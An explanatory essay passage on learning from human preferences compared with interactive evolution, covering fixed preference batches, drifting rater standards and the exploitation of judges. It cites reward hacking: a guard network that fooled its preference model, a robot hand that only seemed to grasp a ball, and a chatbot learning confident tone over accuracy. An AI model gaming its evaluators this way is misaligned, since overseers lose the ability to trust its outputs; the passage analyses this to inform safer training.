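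This is a reason to worry about fixed batches of preferences. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that such batches can be biased and may not cover what the model does later. Their method adds new comparisons during training, and it outperformed existing methods in simulations and on image generation.

The analogy with evolution is weaker when it comes to how abilities arise. A game controller starts with random weights and has to learn to walk. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone judges its answers, so preference training often only has to make the model more likely to use an ability it already has. A fixed batch of judgments may therefore be enough for ordinary requests. Relying on a fixed batch is most dangerous where training pushes the model towards answers unlike any that people judged.

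### What happens when standards move

People who guide interactive evolution probably change their standards as they go, because they rate each generation against what they have just seen and discover what they want by watching. Pref-GUIDE adds evidence from reinforcement learning, where comparing only neighbouring moments improved training.

Short windows help when a trainer's standard rises for every behavior. Suppose a trainer first gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.1, and later gives finding the treasure 0.6 and exploring 0.1. The two scores for exploring conflict, but the comparisons are consistent, since treasure beats exploring and exploring beats standing still. If the trainer instead first prefers robots that explore to robots that head straight for the treasure, and later prefers the reverse, comparisons from different windows contradict each other. The program then averages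 the old and new preferences, and cannot distinguish a mistake by the trainer from something the trainer learned.

Unlike someone training a robot, chatbot raters who judge a fixed batch of answers don't watch the model improve, so they have less reason to raise their expectations as it gets better. Their standards can still change for other reasons. One person who labelled research papers for annoying phrasing was markedly harsher on a different day. Chatbot rating has no equivalent of the five-second window, so developers would need to mix old answers in with new ones and check whether people still judge them the same way.

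Disagreement between raters can look just like drift. If one group judges the first half of a batch and another group judges the second, a change halfway through may mean only that different people were answering. In GUIDE or a NERO session, the program could at least prompt the trainer to say whether they had changed their mind.

### Does stronger training exploit the judge?

Luck alone inflates the winner's score only slowly as a search gets longer, from about 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 equally good controllers to 4.9 with a million. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, like those of the preference model that led evolution to a guard that turned its head frantically. Reinforcement learning can be worse still, because it adjusts the policy step by step in whichever direction raises the predicted reward, whereas evolution relies on chance to produce such a guard.

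The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball shows that mistakes can come from the person as well as the model. New comparisons correct the model when people can see what is wrong, but not if the new clips fool them in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues also halved the rate at which they asked people questions each time the amount of play doubled. People therefore answered about as many questions between the tenth and twentieth hours as between the first and second. This makes sense if early mistakes are the most damaging, but it gives a late exploit ten times as long to develop before people have had the same number of chances to object.

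Interactive evolution in which a person chooses directly offers little evidence about whether search finds ways to fool the person judging. Someone who picks from nine Marios for 20 generations sees 180 controllers, too few for the search to find many ways of fooling them. The evidence comes from systems in which a computer searched for behavior that a model of the person would rate highly, and the results of those systems agree across interactive evolution and learning from human preferences.

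Agnihotri and colleagues identify a weakness of current preference training: the policy can exploit the reward model. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization remove the separate reward model, but the policy still learns from the same human preferences. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the policy can learn to sound confident.

This problem is probably worse for chatbots than for small game networks. A guard has only a few outputs, and a second camera or a count of intruders can expose a false impression. People judge a chatbot by the text it produces, and checking that text may require an expert or an hour's research. Some answers are much easier to check than a guard's alertness, though. If a chatbot writes a program, developers can test it and use the results alongside people's opinions, much as the task score kept the four-legged robot from exploiting its preference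 model.
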